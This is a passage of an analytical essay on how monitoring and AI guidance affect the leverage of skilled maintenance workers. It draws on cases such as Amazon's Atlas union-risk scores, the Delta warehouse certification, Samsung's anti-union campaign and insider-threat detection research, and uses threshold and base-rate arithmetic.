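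Whether this would work is less certain. The Norwegian trial suggests that doctors can use AI for months and keep their skill, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that learners do better when they have to think a problem through. But doctors at the Polish clinics still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused that fall, alternating between guided and unguided work isn't enough alone. Drills also cover only the faults somebody has thought of.

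Training also has to compete with production. In car repair shops, the person best able to teach is often busy with the hardest job, according to *AI can help the automotive technician shortage with learning* (Lapolla, 2026). Lapolla, a company founder proposing a training scheme, argues that AI could answer learners' routine questions so that they interrupt the expert less. That could make apprenticeships cheaper to keep, provided the software explains the reason for each step. Even so, a plant manager with a yearly budget may be reluctant to take a machine and two veterans out of production to train people for a fault that might not occur for five years.

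Drills that worked would restore the skill to workers who could then refuse to use it. An owner worried about that could limit the training to, for example, managers, the manufacturer's engineers or a small, well-paid group with little reason to strike. The plant would then have people who could fix rare faults, but most of its maintainers would have no more leverage than before. The owner could also film the drills to give the software the examples of rare repairs it lacks.

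## Whether monitoring detects organising in time to stop it

An owner who still depends on maintainers can try to keep them from acting together. Monitoring helps if it reveals organising, the steps by which workers agree to act together, while few people have joined. Amazon and Samsung have both tried to detect organising early, and legal cases have revealed their methods in unusual detail. Neither company's targets ran a chip factory or data center, but Samsung's repaired machines for a living.

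### Why the first few people matter

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the American sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives the standard explanation of why timing matters. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will act without waiting for anyone. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes as well.

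If 100 workers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the worker with threshold 0 walks out, the worker with threshold 1 follows, and each new striker brings out the next until all 100 are out. If one worker's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first worker still walks out but nobody follows, and the strike ends with one striker. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of general discontent would hardly distinguish the two workforces.

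Dismissing one person before the strike has a similar effect, and the result depends on who it is.

| Change before the strike | Number who strike |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One worker's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Employer dismisses the worker with threshold 0 | 0 |
| Employer dismisses the worker with threshold 1 | 1 |
| Employer dismisses the worker with threshold 60 | 60 |

Sixty strikers could shut down most plants, so the employer has to find one of the first few people in the chain. This is hard because nobody can observe a worker's threshold for joining a strike, and the person who complains loudest may not be the one who would walk out first.

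The example is also unusually fragile, because each worker depends on exactly one other. If there were instead two workers at each threshold from 0 to 49, raising one worker's threshold from 1 to 2 would make no difference, and all 100 would still strike. To stop the strike near the start, the employer would have to dismiss both workers with threshold 0, or all four with thresholds 1 and 2. Dismissals can also anger other workers enough to lower their thresholds.

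Unions partly solve the threshold problem by having workers sign membership cards privately, so nobody has to take a public stand until many have signed. An employer who wants to intervene early therefore has to notice the campaign while it is still mostly private.

### What Amazon's Atlas scores

Amazon tries to estimate where such campaigns will occur. Its method became public through a dispute with Unifor, a Canadian union, over a warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver. According to Jacobin's *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026), Unifor supplied internal Amazon documents disclosed in public hearings. The documents include manager training and lists of warehouses with active union threats.

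Amazon's model, Atlas, gives each warehouse a score from 100 to 900, and a low score means a high risk of union activity. Breese (2026) reports in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* that the model uses "hundreds of data points", including Reddit posts, answers to internal staff surveys, facts about the workplace and any earlier industrial action. Amazon also sorts the warehouses into five tiers, from tier 1, where it considers activity imminent, to tier 5, where it sees no immediate risk.

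In *Amazon’s Organizing Map*, Press (2026) explains that tier 1 covered sites where workers were already signing cards or a union was running a direct campaign, so it was mostly a list of known disputes. It contained sixteen warehouses in the United States, Canada and Britain. The two British ones were in Sutton Coldfield and near Coventry. According to Press, the data in the documents dates from 2024, and Coventry's workers had already gone on strike in January 2023, so no model was needed to find a union there.

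Tier 2 is a better test of early detection, because it covered places that Amazon thought might be heading towards a campaign. The company recorded workers' complaints at each one. Workers complained about the women's restrooms in Portland, favouritism by managers in Chicago, and noise and the choice of music at a New Jersey warehouse.

The tier 2 site with the lowest score, 223, was a warehouse in Riverside, California, where workers complained about the pace of stowing and picking goods. It has since had three walkouts, the latest on 2 September 2026. Amazon had therefore identified a real risk, but it either did too little about it or took steps that failed. One case can't establish how accurate the scores are. That would require the record of every warehouse, including those that scored badly but stayed quiet and those that scored well but then organised.

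False alarms may not matter much to Amazon. If managers respond to a bad score by repairing the restrooms, they lose little even if nobody was planning a union, and workers win a concession without threatening anything. Amazon presents this kind of response as the purpose of Atlas, which a spokesperson told Breese helps the company see where workers need more support.

The passages quoted from the documents show that Amazon predicts union activity from data, but not that it uses AI to do so. Several articles describe Atlas as AI, including Rosenblum's *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (2026), but none of the passages that Breese or Rosenblum quotes mentions AI. Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) quotes a description of Atlas as a "labour risk framework", which could mean machine learning, a simple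 weighted average or something in between.

Amazon also denies that Atlas monitors individuals. Its spokesperson told Breese that the scores concern whole sites, and that the company does not track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership. That may well be true of the scores, and a score for a whole warehouse can't identify the worker with threshold 1. But the same set of documents covers how managers should look for influential people.

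In *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, Sagan (2026) reports that Amazon trains staff to find "informal leaders", employees who can influence their colleagues. Managers are supposed to talk to these employees often, hoping they will volunteer useful information, and can use them to spread facts about the company and the union. Press found that Amazon's list of concerns for one air-freight hub in California included "Internal Activists". Amazon could therefore use Atlas to identify which warehouse to worry about and leave managers to find the people.

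The training also forbids managers to threaten, interrogate or spy on workers, or to make them promises. For example, a manager who overhears plans for a union meeting at a local restaurant should not then go to eat there. Because the slides were for Canada, where Press notes that provincial laws restrict what employers can do, they are weak evidence about how managers behave elsewhere.

The labour board never assessed any of this. Sagan reports that it refused to let Unifor use the training documents as evidence because the union's complaints had not raised the issue of training. The account of what Amazon did after it learned of the Delta campaign comes from separate board decisions.

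### The Delta warehouse

Unifor began organising in Delta in June 2023, and the campaign became public that autumn. In February 2024 Amazon sent in what it called its Rapid Response Team. According to Press, managers from elsewhere in Canada and the United States spoke to workers one at a time, and workers who were away received phone calls described as wellness checks. Amazon said the team was there to find and address workplace concerns. The board found that the union campaign was one reason for sending the team, and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the campaign.

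Amazon had months of warning, though probably not from Atlas. The documents put Delta in tier 1, but by the time the team arrived, the union had been campaigning openly since the previous autumn. The documents don't show when Amazon first noticed the campaign, so we can't tell from them whether it detected anything while the workers were still being discreet.

Amazon also hired more people. Phan Nay (2026) explains in *Inside the Amazon Decertification Campaign* that in British Columbia, a union is certified without a vote if it signs up at least 55 per cent of the workers, and gets a vote if it signs up at least 45 per cent. Hiring people who don't sign lowers the percentage even if no existing worker changes their mind. Suppose a union has signed cards from 440 of a warehouse's 800 workers, exactly 55 per cent. If the warehouse hires 50 people who don't sign, the union's share falls to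 about 52 per cent and it has to win a vote. If 178 new employees don't sign, the share falls below 45 per cent and there is no vote.

Press quotes messages in which the site leader told a regional finance manager that he needed more "volumes", meaning goods to handle. They discussed sending an extra 400,000 items through the warehouse, which would justify fifty new hires. Amazon could use this tactic without information about individual workers, as long as it knew that a campaign was under way and roughly how close it might be to the threshold.

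The union's application in May 2024 went to a vote, but officials sealed the ballots while the two sides argued about Amazon's conduct. In July 2025 the board found that Amazon had broken the law by hiring unnecessary workers and by bombarding employees with anti-union messages. Doorey (2025), in *How Three Simple Labor Laws Helped Unions Organize Amazon, UBER*, quotes the board's conclusion that this conduct made it difficult to find out what the employees really wanted. The board therefore certified the union without counting the ballots, a remedy it had used only 13 times since 2014.

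Amazon appealed to a three-member panel and lost. heise online's *Canadian Labor Department strongly criticizes Amazon.com* reports that the panel noted unions often accuse employers of padding their staff lists but can rarely prove it. In Delta the managers had written their reasons down, and an employer more careful about its messages might have got away with the same tactic.

The certification therefore doesn't show that the campaign survived Amazon's response. Nobody knows how the vote went. Amazon's spokesperson told Phan Nay that the board's decision undermined employees' right to be heard, and some employees agreed. One of them, a process assistant who assigns work to others, helped run an Instagram account that urged colleagues to leave the union. She said the account had 10 to 15 supporters and no connection with management, but Unifor alleges that managers created it or helped to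 create it.

Bargaining over a first contract then took more than a year. In September 2025 Amazon announced pay rises at its other warehouses around Vancouver but not at Delta. In its complaint, Unifor (2025) alleges that managers blamed the union's arrival for Delta's exclusion and made the announcement in the same week as meetings with workers that the board had ordered Amazon to allow. Workers at a nearby warehouse were due to get $2.05 to $2.85 more an hour. Amazon cited a legal freeze on employment conditions, but Hanvelt (2026), the board's vice-chair, ruled that withholding the rise broke the labour code and ordered equal increases with back pay.

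The hardest issue was how fast people had to work. The mediator found that Amazon wanted the union to accept its current productivity policies as reasonable while keeping the right to change them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *BC labour board strips Amazon of lockout right, orders arbitration*. Amazon called this hard bargaining. In August 2026 the board ordered the two sides to let an arbitrator settle the contract, which also took away Amazon's right to lock the workers out.

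The arbitrator issued the contract on 13 November 2026, almost three and a half years after the campaign began. It is the first at any Amazon site in North America and covers about 800 workers. Progressive International's *Amazon Workers Have Won a First North American Contract* (2026) reports that top pay for ordinary warehouse workers will reach about C$29 an hour by 2028, and describes the union's ability to challenge the pace of work as even more important. Amazon says most of the terms resemble what workers already had, according to ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026).

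The contract may not last. Amazon has asked a court to overturn the arbitration order, and employees have voted on whether to remove the union. Officials have sealed those ballots too. Doorey explains in *The Odyssey* that the contract becomes void if the board allows the count and the union loses.

### Persuading everyone at Bessemer

Amazon did better at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted 1,798 to 738 against joining a union in 2021. US labour officials ordered a second vote, partly because Amazon had arranged for a mailbox at the warehouse entrance, which could have made workers think the company was watching who voted. The second count, in 2022, was much closer, at 993 to 875 against the union, with 416 ballots in dispute. In 2024 a judge at the federal labour board ordered a third vote.

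For *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), the sociologist Teke Wiggin interviewed workers about the campaign and found that Amazon had used its everyday management software against the union. The company sent anti-union messages through the devices and app that workers used for their jobs. It also relaxed enforcement of productivity rules during the campaign, which Wiggin calls algorithmic slack-cutting.

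Neither tactic requires the employer to know who the organisers are. In Granovetter's example, raising all 100 thresholds by one stops the strike because nobody is willing to go first. A system that reaches every worker every day might do that more reliably than searching for ringleaders.

Interviews can't show how many votes the software changed, though. Amazon also held mandatory meetings, and some workers simply didn't want a union. Amazon's methods failed at Staten Island in New York, where workers with similar devices and the same national labour law voted to unionise in 2022.

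### Samsung's repair technicians

Samsung went much further in monitoring individuals, and the workers it targeted did jobs closer to maintenance. They repaired phones and household appliances for Samsung Electronics Service, a subsidiary of Samsung Electronics, but most officially worked for subcontractors. They formed a union in July 2013, despite Samsung's long-standing policy of avoiding unions.

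Managers responded with a secret campaign to break the union. According to the Seoul court that later tried them, they collected information on union members' marriages, debts and mental health, and used it to press them to leave. They also arranged for subcontractors where the union was strong to close, and drew out negotiations. After one local union leader killed himself in 2014, Samsung secretly paid his father to hold a family funeral instead of a union one.

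This is much more precise than a score for a whole warehouse. A manager who knows about a technician's debts knows what would make that technician give in. Subcontracting also helped Samsung, which could remove an entire group of organisers by ending a contract with a small company, without dismissing anybody itself.

Yet the technicians kept the union alive, and in April 2018, after almost five years, the subsidiary agreed to recognise it and employ about 8,000 technicians directly. Two months earlier, prosecutors searching Samsung's offices over an unrelated bribery case had found thousands of files about the campaign, and the investigation was still under way at the time of the settlement. The discovery of the files presumably did more to produce the settlement than the technicians' own bargaining power.

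In December 2019 the Seoul Central District Court convicted more than two dozen people. It sentenced Lee Sang-hoon, the chairman of Samsung Electronics' board, and Kang Kyung-hoon, a vice-president, to 18 months in prison each. In August 2020 an appeal court acquitted Lee because prosecutors had obtained key files outside the terms of their search warrant. The appeal court upheld Kang's conviction but cut his sentence to 16 months. South Korea's Supreme Court confirmed both outcomes in February 2021.

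The convictions show that courts can punish this kind of monitoring, even at a very powerful company. But they came more than six years after the campaign began and depended on a lucky search. The 2019 verdict did little for workers who had left the union in 2014 because of what managers knew about them.

### Legal limits and union contracts

Few laws directly prohibit an employer from predicting where workers will organise. US federal law forbids employers from spying on union activity or making workers think they are being spied on. The federal labour board can order a company to rehire a dismissed organiser with back pay, but it can't impose fines. In 2022 its general counsel, the official who decides which cases to bring, proposed stricter limits on electronic monitoring that might interfere with organising. A successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

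Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required larger companies to assess the risks when they use automated systems to infer things such as an employee's performance, behaviour or movements from systematic observation. This might discourage careless monitoring, but the rules don't ban it. In October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers relied on software to discipline or dismiss people.

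A European Union directive on platform work, which covers people who get jobs through apps, addresses the problem much more directly. It bars platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights such as joining a union or taking collective action. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. But it doesn't cover ordinary employees in a fab or a warehouse, and because the ban concerns personal data, it might not apply to a model that scored only whole sites.

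Union contracts can be more specific. The 2023 contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters, a large American union, prohibits cameras in delivery vehicles from filming the driver. The research organisation Equitable Growth surveyed union members about such terms in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). A contract can protect maintainers in a later dispute, for example by keeping recordings from a repair headset away from managers who handle discipline. But workers don't yet have a contract when they first discuss forming a union, so it can't protect those conversations.

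Laws on how unions gain recognition have probably made more difference than laws on monitoring. At Staten Island the union won its vote in 2022, but Amazon still disputes the result. Smith (2026), in *NLRB Orders Amazon to Bargain Despite Company's Objections*, reports that the federal labour board ordered the company to bargain only in April 2026. The workers still have no contract. In Delta, British Columbia, the union might have lost its vote, yet the workers got a contract because the provincial labour board could certify the union and then send the dispute to an arbitrator. King (2026), in *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History*, argues that without such powers employers have an incentive to break the law, since a ruling against them may come too late to matter.

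Union recognition doesn't help workers if the employer leaves. About 230 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Laval, Quebec, formed the company's first Canadian union. Before they could get a contract, Amazon closed all seven of its sites in the province and laid off thousands of people. Amazon said the closures were unrelated to the union, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. A chipmaker could hardly do the same, because its factories cost billions of dollars and take years to replace.

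### Detection, delay and defeat

In these cases, whether monitoring worked depends on what it was supposed to achieve. The table separates the results by aim, and its last column covers the employer's whole response, not just monitoring.

| Case | Early detection | Delay | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Delta | No evidence of detection before the campaign was public | Almost three and a half years to a contract | Not so far |
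| Amazon, Riverside | Yes, Amazon flagged the site before the walkouts | Unknown | No |
| Amazon, Bessemer | No clear evidence | Yes, after two lost votes | So far |
| Samsung technicians | Detailed information on individuals, mostly after the union formed | Almost five years to recognition | No |

Riverside is the only one of these cases in which the employer seems to have had an early warning, and the warning didn't prevent the walkouts. This counts against the argument that monitoring will end workers' leverage. But the sample is biased towards cases where organising wasn't stopped early. If a manager notices the first conversation, moves one worker to another shift and hears no more about it, no union forms, no court demands the documents and no reporter writes about it. Early detection could be working well in many places without leaving any public evidence.

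The monitoring in these cases was also crude by current standards. Atlas drew on surveys and public posts, and the Samsung campaign began in 2013. A headset that guides repairs could record everything a technician says during a shift, and today's language models could search the recordings for signs of a dispute. Nobody has published evidence of an employer doing this. Even if an employer did, workers could still talk at home, although they would have to know whom to trust.

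Organising is in one respect harder to detect among maintainers than among warehouse workers, because there are so few maintainers. Twelve diagnosticians in a plant of 800 people are 1.5 per cent of the workforce, so even if they all became furious, the site's average would barely change. But a manager can watch 12 people without software.

Amazon's main tactic at Delta, hiring extra warehouse workers to dilute support for the union, would also work less well against maintenance workers, because the new hires couldn't repair a lithography machine. AI guidance could change that by enabling them to replace existing maintenance workers as well as dilute union support.

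Delay could therefore hurt maintainers more than it hurt the workers at Delta, whose jobs were about as easy to fill in 2026 as in 2023. If the owner of the hypothetical fab used those three and a half years to improve its guidance system and cut the replacement time from 60 days to 6, the maintainers might win recognition but would have only a tenth of their original leverage when they negotiated a contract.

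## Whether monitoring can tell deliberate harm from ordinary faults

A maintainer acting alone can cost an owner money by damaging a machine or putting little effort into repairing it. Monitoring would weaken this kind of resistance too if it could distinguish the few deliberate acts from the faults, mistakes and slow repairs that occur in any plant.

### What a fab already records

While a machine processes a wafer, sensors record pressure, temperature, gas flow and power over time, producing a sensor trace. Fabs also keep access logs of who entered an area, logged in to a machine or changed a setting. Maintenance records show which parts a technician replaced and the test wafer measurements taken afterwards.

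Fault-detection software compares each new trace with traces from runs that produced good wafers. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its average. If normal readings follow a bell curve, a healthy sensor sets off a false alarm on about 0.27 per cent of wafers, so a machine with 100 independent sensors would have at least one false alarm on about 24 per cent of wafers. Engineers therefore widen the limits or use software that analyses the readings together.

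Other software estimates the quality of a wafer without measuring it. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks*, use sensor readings to predict properties such as roughness and electrical resistance, with a separate software module for each stage of production. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025) describes how to trace a defect back to the process step that caused it.

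*SemiFA* combines several of these records. In one example, the software connects a straight scratch on a wafer with an abnormal pressure reading in the vacuum chuck, which holds the wafer in place. In another, it considers how long a blade has been in use. A full report offers two or three possible causes and several recommendations. The equipment data in these examples is synthetic, so they don't show how well the method would work in a chip factory.

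Even a correct report of this kind wouldn't show anyone's intentions. The pressure reading is the same whether a part wore out early, a tired technician made a mistake or somebody caused the fault deliberately. An access log can show that a particular technician worked on the machine the day before. This is weak evidence of deliberate harm, because technicians spend much of their time on machines that are already failing, and the best diagnostician in the plant may well have worked on more of them than anyone else.

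### Five people among 5,000

The rarity of sabotage makes the problem worse. Suppose a chipmaker employs 5,000 technicians, of whom five mean harm. A monitoring system flags 90 per cent of the people who mean harm and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 4.5 of the five and about 50 of the other 4,995, which makes about 54 alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

4.5 / (4.5 + 49.95) = 0.083

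or about 8 per cent. For half the alarms to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of innocent technicians, less than a tenth of the original rate. Repeated checks add more false alarms. If the system ran every month and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would flag about 570 innocent technicians at least once in a year.

An owner could follow up the 54 alarms with a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about four guilty people and, on average, 0.5 innocent people. But the mistakes would probably overlap, since both checks could flag somebody who works odd hours on the least reliable machines. Monitoring can still help by narrowing 5,000 people down to 54. An employer who punished all 54 would lose about 50 innocent technicians, though a ruler who cared less about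 false accusations might do it anyway.

### Published results on insider threats

Insider-threat detection is the search for employees who harm their own organisation. Much of the research in this field uses CERT, a family of synthetic datasets from Carnegie Mellon University that imitate a company's logins, emails, file access, web browsing and connected devices. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a common approach, in which software learns normal behaviour from attack-free data and flags departures from it.

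Bad actors are far more common in CERT than they are likely to be in a fab. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version has 70 among 1,000 employees and another has 99 among 2,000. The table applies the system from the example above, with the same error rates, to each group.

| Workforce | People who mean harm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
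| Invented chipmaker, 5,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| CERT, 2,000 | 99 | 89 | 19 | 82% |
| CERT, 1,000 | 70 | 63 | 9 | 87% |

A system that scores very well on this data could therefore be nearly useless for identifying saboteurs among real technicians. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce more alerts than analysts can handle, and that some published performance measures don't account for this.

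Recent systems have reduced the problem without solving it. On the CERT data, which covers 1,000 employees, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms from about 80 a day with simple rules to 6.3. At that rate, a workforce of 5,000 would produce about 32 false alarms a day. Another method in the comparison raised 0.4 false alarms a day but caught almost nobody. The paper treats CERT as data from a real company, but the employees are simulated, so the results may not carry over to an actual workplace.

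Language models can read logs too. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 385 logs, of which four contained a threat. Both models found all four. GPT-4o also raised false alarms on slightly more than 10 per cent of the harmless logs, so only about one in ten of its alarms was right. Sonnet 3.7 raised considerably fewer false alarms. Both models are now old, and four threats are too few to estimate reliably how often either would miss one.

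Rare behaviour is also hard to learn from. The training data in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) had 172,970 normal sequences of activity and only 339 malicious ones, so the researchers duplicated the malicious ones until the two groups were equal. This stops the software from ignoring them, but the copies add no information about other attacks. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises CERT for its narrow range of behaviour and its lack of modern records such as workplace chats and job tickets. For maintainers, a more basic gap is that nothing in CERT describes how well somebody carried out a repair.

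### The TSMC leak

Monitoring is better at catching people who copy secrets, as a 2025 case at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illustrates. Prosecutors said that a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026). The information concerned the etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre chips. Prosecutors told the Taipei Times (2025) that he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machine and qualify as a supplier for those chips.

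TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them and reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025. The company said its "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms" had identified the problem early, according to The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*. But the prosecutors' dates show that the requests had begun at least a year and a half before. In April 2026 a court sentenced the former engineer to ten years in prison and three other people to between two and six years. The Supreme Court rejected the last appeals in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

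Investigators found copies of TSMC's trade secrets in the cloud storage of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, where there was no innocent reason for them to be. A half-hearted diagnosis is harder to identify because the only evidence is a longer repair, which can also happen when a conscientious technician struggles with a hard fault.

Routine monitoring may miss even the copying of documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents and said the case came from an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military. If the allegation is true, it suggests that evidence of copying can go unexamined until somebody has another reason to look.

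### When an employer rewards what it can measure

An owner who can't observe how much effort a worker puts into a diagnosis might instead reward the parts of the job that the data record. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire. In one of their examples, a production worker also looks after a machine. If the employer pays for each item produced and can't measure how well the worker treats the machine, the worker has a reason to neglect it.

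In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, *t*1, and an unmeasured one, *t*2. The cost of effort to the worker, *C*, depends only on the total. Let *a*1 and *a*2 be what the employer pays for an extra unit of effort on each task, and let *C*′ be the cost to the worker of that extra unit. The worker will put effort into both tasks only if

*a*1 = *C*′(*t*1 + *t*2) = *a*2

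The employer can't measure the second task, so the bonus for it, *a*2, is zero. Any bonus for the first task then draws all the worker's effort to that task. If the job is worthless without the second task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

Suppose a fab pays technicians for each alarm they clear, and a pump stops three times in a week. A technician who spends half an hour restarting it each time gets three payments for 90 minutes' work. One who spends four hours finding and fixing the cause gets one payment, although that repair is worth far more to the plant. A monitoring system that counted cleared alarms would rate the first technician higher.

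A fixed wage avoids this distortion only under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. This is reasonable for a technician who is content with the job, but not for one who is angry with the owner. The no-shirking wage doesn't solve the problem either, because fear of dismissal motivates only work that the employer can check.

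Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest reducing the problem by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A fab could give bonuses to technicians who do scheduled cleaning and pay its diagnosticians a salary. The model also implies that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main work is hard to measure. The fab might therefore set strict rules against side work for its diagnosticians without scoring their diagnoses.

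### How people react to monitoring

Studies of ordinary workplaces give little reason to think that monitoring makes people work better. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with performance on assigned tasks and 0.19 with stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Performance didn't improve where employers gave no reason for the monitoring. Ravid and colleagues later published a larger version, in which they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

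Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, reached a similar result from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, which includes wasting resources and deliberately working less than agreed. The last correlation is small and comes from only 11 samples, and employers may have introduced monitoring in some places because people were already breaking rules.

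An experiment can separate these explanations. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to say they damaged property, ignored instructions or worked slowly on purpose. The researchers then told half of another 200 employees that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave all 200 a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who expected surveillance cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct, because they see whoever is watching as responsible for it. The effect was weaker when people felt the experimenters had treated them fairly.

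Yet monitoring can deter people when the employer checks for a particular act and punishes it. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has reduced theft by restaurant workers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 telemarketing workers. Cheating increased when monitoring seemed weaker, although many workers still didn't cheat.

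These results are compatible. A technician who knows that the fab logs every file transfer may be less likely to copy files, but may also resent the logging and take less care over a diagnosis that nobody can check. None of the studies tested skilled repair work. Cheating on a short research task is also very different from damaging a machine, so the studies are better evidence about effort and minor rule-breaking than about sabotage.

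### Comparing a technician's choices with an AI's

AI guidance could make withheld effort easier to detect. A system that could work out the right repair could compare its choices with each technician's. One slow diagnosis doesn't show that a technician is withholding effort, but a long series of choices worse than the evidence justified would be suspicious.

To judge a technician fairly, the system would need a record of what the technician could see and hear at the time, because the right answer often looks obvious once someone has found it. It would also have to account for the difficulty of each fault, since managers tend to give the hardest ones to the best technicians. Finally, it would have to allow for the possibility that several next steps are reasonable, and that a veteran who ignores its advice may have relevant knowledge that is missing from its data.

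The monitoring system would also need many comparable cases. Suppose conscientious technicians take an unnecessarily long route in 20 per cent of hard diagnoses, and technicians who are withholding effort take one in 40 per cent. To flag 90 per cent of those withholding effort and only 1 per cent of the others, the system would need about 60 hard diagnoses from each person. A technician who handles one a week would reach that number in a little over a year, but a repair that comes up twice in a career would never provide enough cases.

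Those are the same error rates as in the earlier example, so if only five of the 5,000 technicians were withholding effort, 92 per cent of the alarms would still be false. But withheld effort is probably much more common than sabotage. If 500 technicians were withholding effort, about 91 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Such monitoring could therefore detect widespread slow work quite well but still be poor at finding a lone saboteur.

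An AI system that can judge the right repair can nearly guide a newcomer through it. The owner could then replace a slow technician without proving the delay was deliberate. AI may be able to judge repairs a little before it can guide them, because it is easier to assess a diagnosis once the cause is known. But for the rarest faults, where maintainers are hardest to replace, the system would have too few examples to do either.

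### Which acts become riskier

Monitoring mostly raises the risk of acts that leave a specific record with no innocent explanation.

| Act | Likely effect of better monitoring |
|---|---|
| Copying confidential files | Riskier, because copies and access records can identify the person |
| Changing a machine's settings without authorisation | Riskier where each person has a separate login |
| Reporting maintenance that nobody did | Riskier where sensors can confirm the work |
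| Withholding effort on common faults | Riskier if AI can make a fair comparison over many repairs |
| Withholding effort on rare faults | Still ambiguous |
| Not volunteering what one knows | Still ambiguous, since nobody can tell what was left unsaid |

A group slowdown is easier to detect than one person's. Suppose repairs take four hours on average, with a standard deviation of three hours, and 50 technicians do ten each in a month. If they all take 20 per cent longer, the average rises by 0.8 hours. Chance would typically move the average of 500 repairs by only about 0.13 hours, so the owner would almost certainly notice. Chance would typically move the average of one technician's ten repairs by about 0.95 hours, so the same slowdown would not stand out from ordinary variation. The slowdown that supervisors noticed at TRW was also a group one, involving every shift.

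Uncertainty about whether a delay is deliberate protects a lone technician, but it also limits what the technician can win. An owner who thinks a machine is merely difficult to repair has no reason to offer a concession. Maintainers can gain leverage from slow work only by letting the owner know that it is deliberate and what would end it, and they can then no longer pass it off as the result of an ordinary fault.

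## What happened when workers threatened to leave highly automated plants

The biggest recent test of an open strike threat in chipmaking took place at Samsung Electronics, which makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Its workers went on strike in 2024 with little visible effect. In 2026 they threatened a much larger strike and won very large bonuses without carrying it out.

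### The 2024 strike

Samsung had avoided unions for more than 50 years, and its campaign against its repair technicians was part of that policy. By 2024, about a quarter of its 125,000 employees had joined its largest union, which called a three-day strike on 8 July. The union counted 6,540 strikers, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chip division's 70,000 employees, and said that more than 5,000 of the strikers worked in chip equipment, manufacturing or process development. Yet the production lines kept running on three shifts a day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Union Aiming for 'Production Disruption' Becomes a Variable*.

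The union extended the strike, but members worried about lost pay and gradually returned to work. The strike ended after 25 days. Asia Business Daily's *'Real Strike' Looms as Samsung Union Grows More Hardline* puts the number of strikers closer to 5,000 and reports that Samsung had less to lose because the chip market was only just recovering from a slump.

This shows that a strike by thousands of equipment and manufacturing workers isn't enough to stop an automated fab. It doesn't prove that the strikers were easy to replace, because Samsung had good reason to keep quiet about any problems, and a fab can probably lose a tenth of its staff for a few weeks if the others postpone less urgent work.

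### One night in April 2026

Two years later, demand for AI servers had made memory chips scarce, and Samsung's quarterly profit had grown nearly eightfold to a record. Its Korean rival SK Hynix had agreed in September 2025 to pay its workers 10 per cent of annual operating profit as bonuses for ten years, with no cap. Samsung's unions wanted 15 per cent, an end to the company's cap on bonuses and a 7 per cent pay rise, according to *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026).

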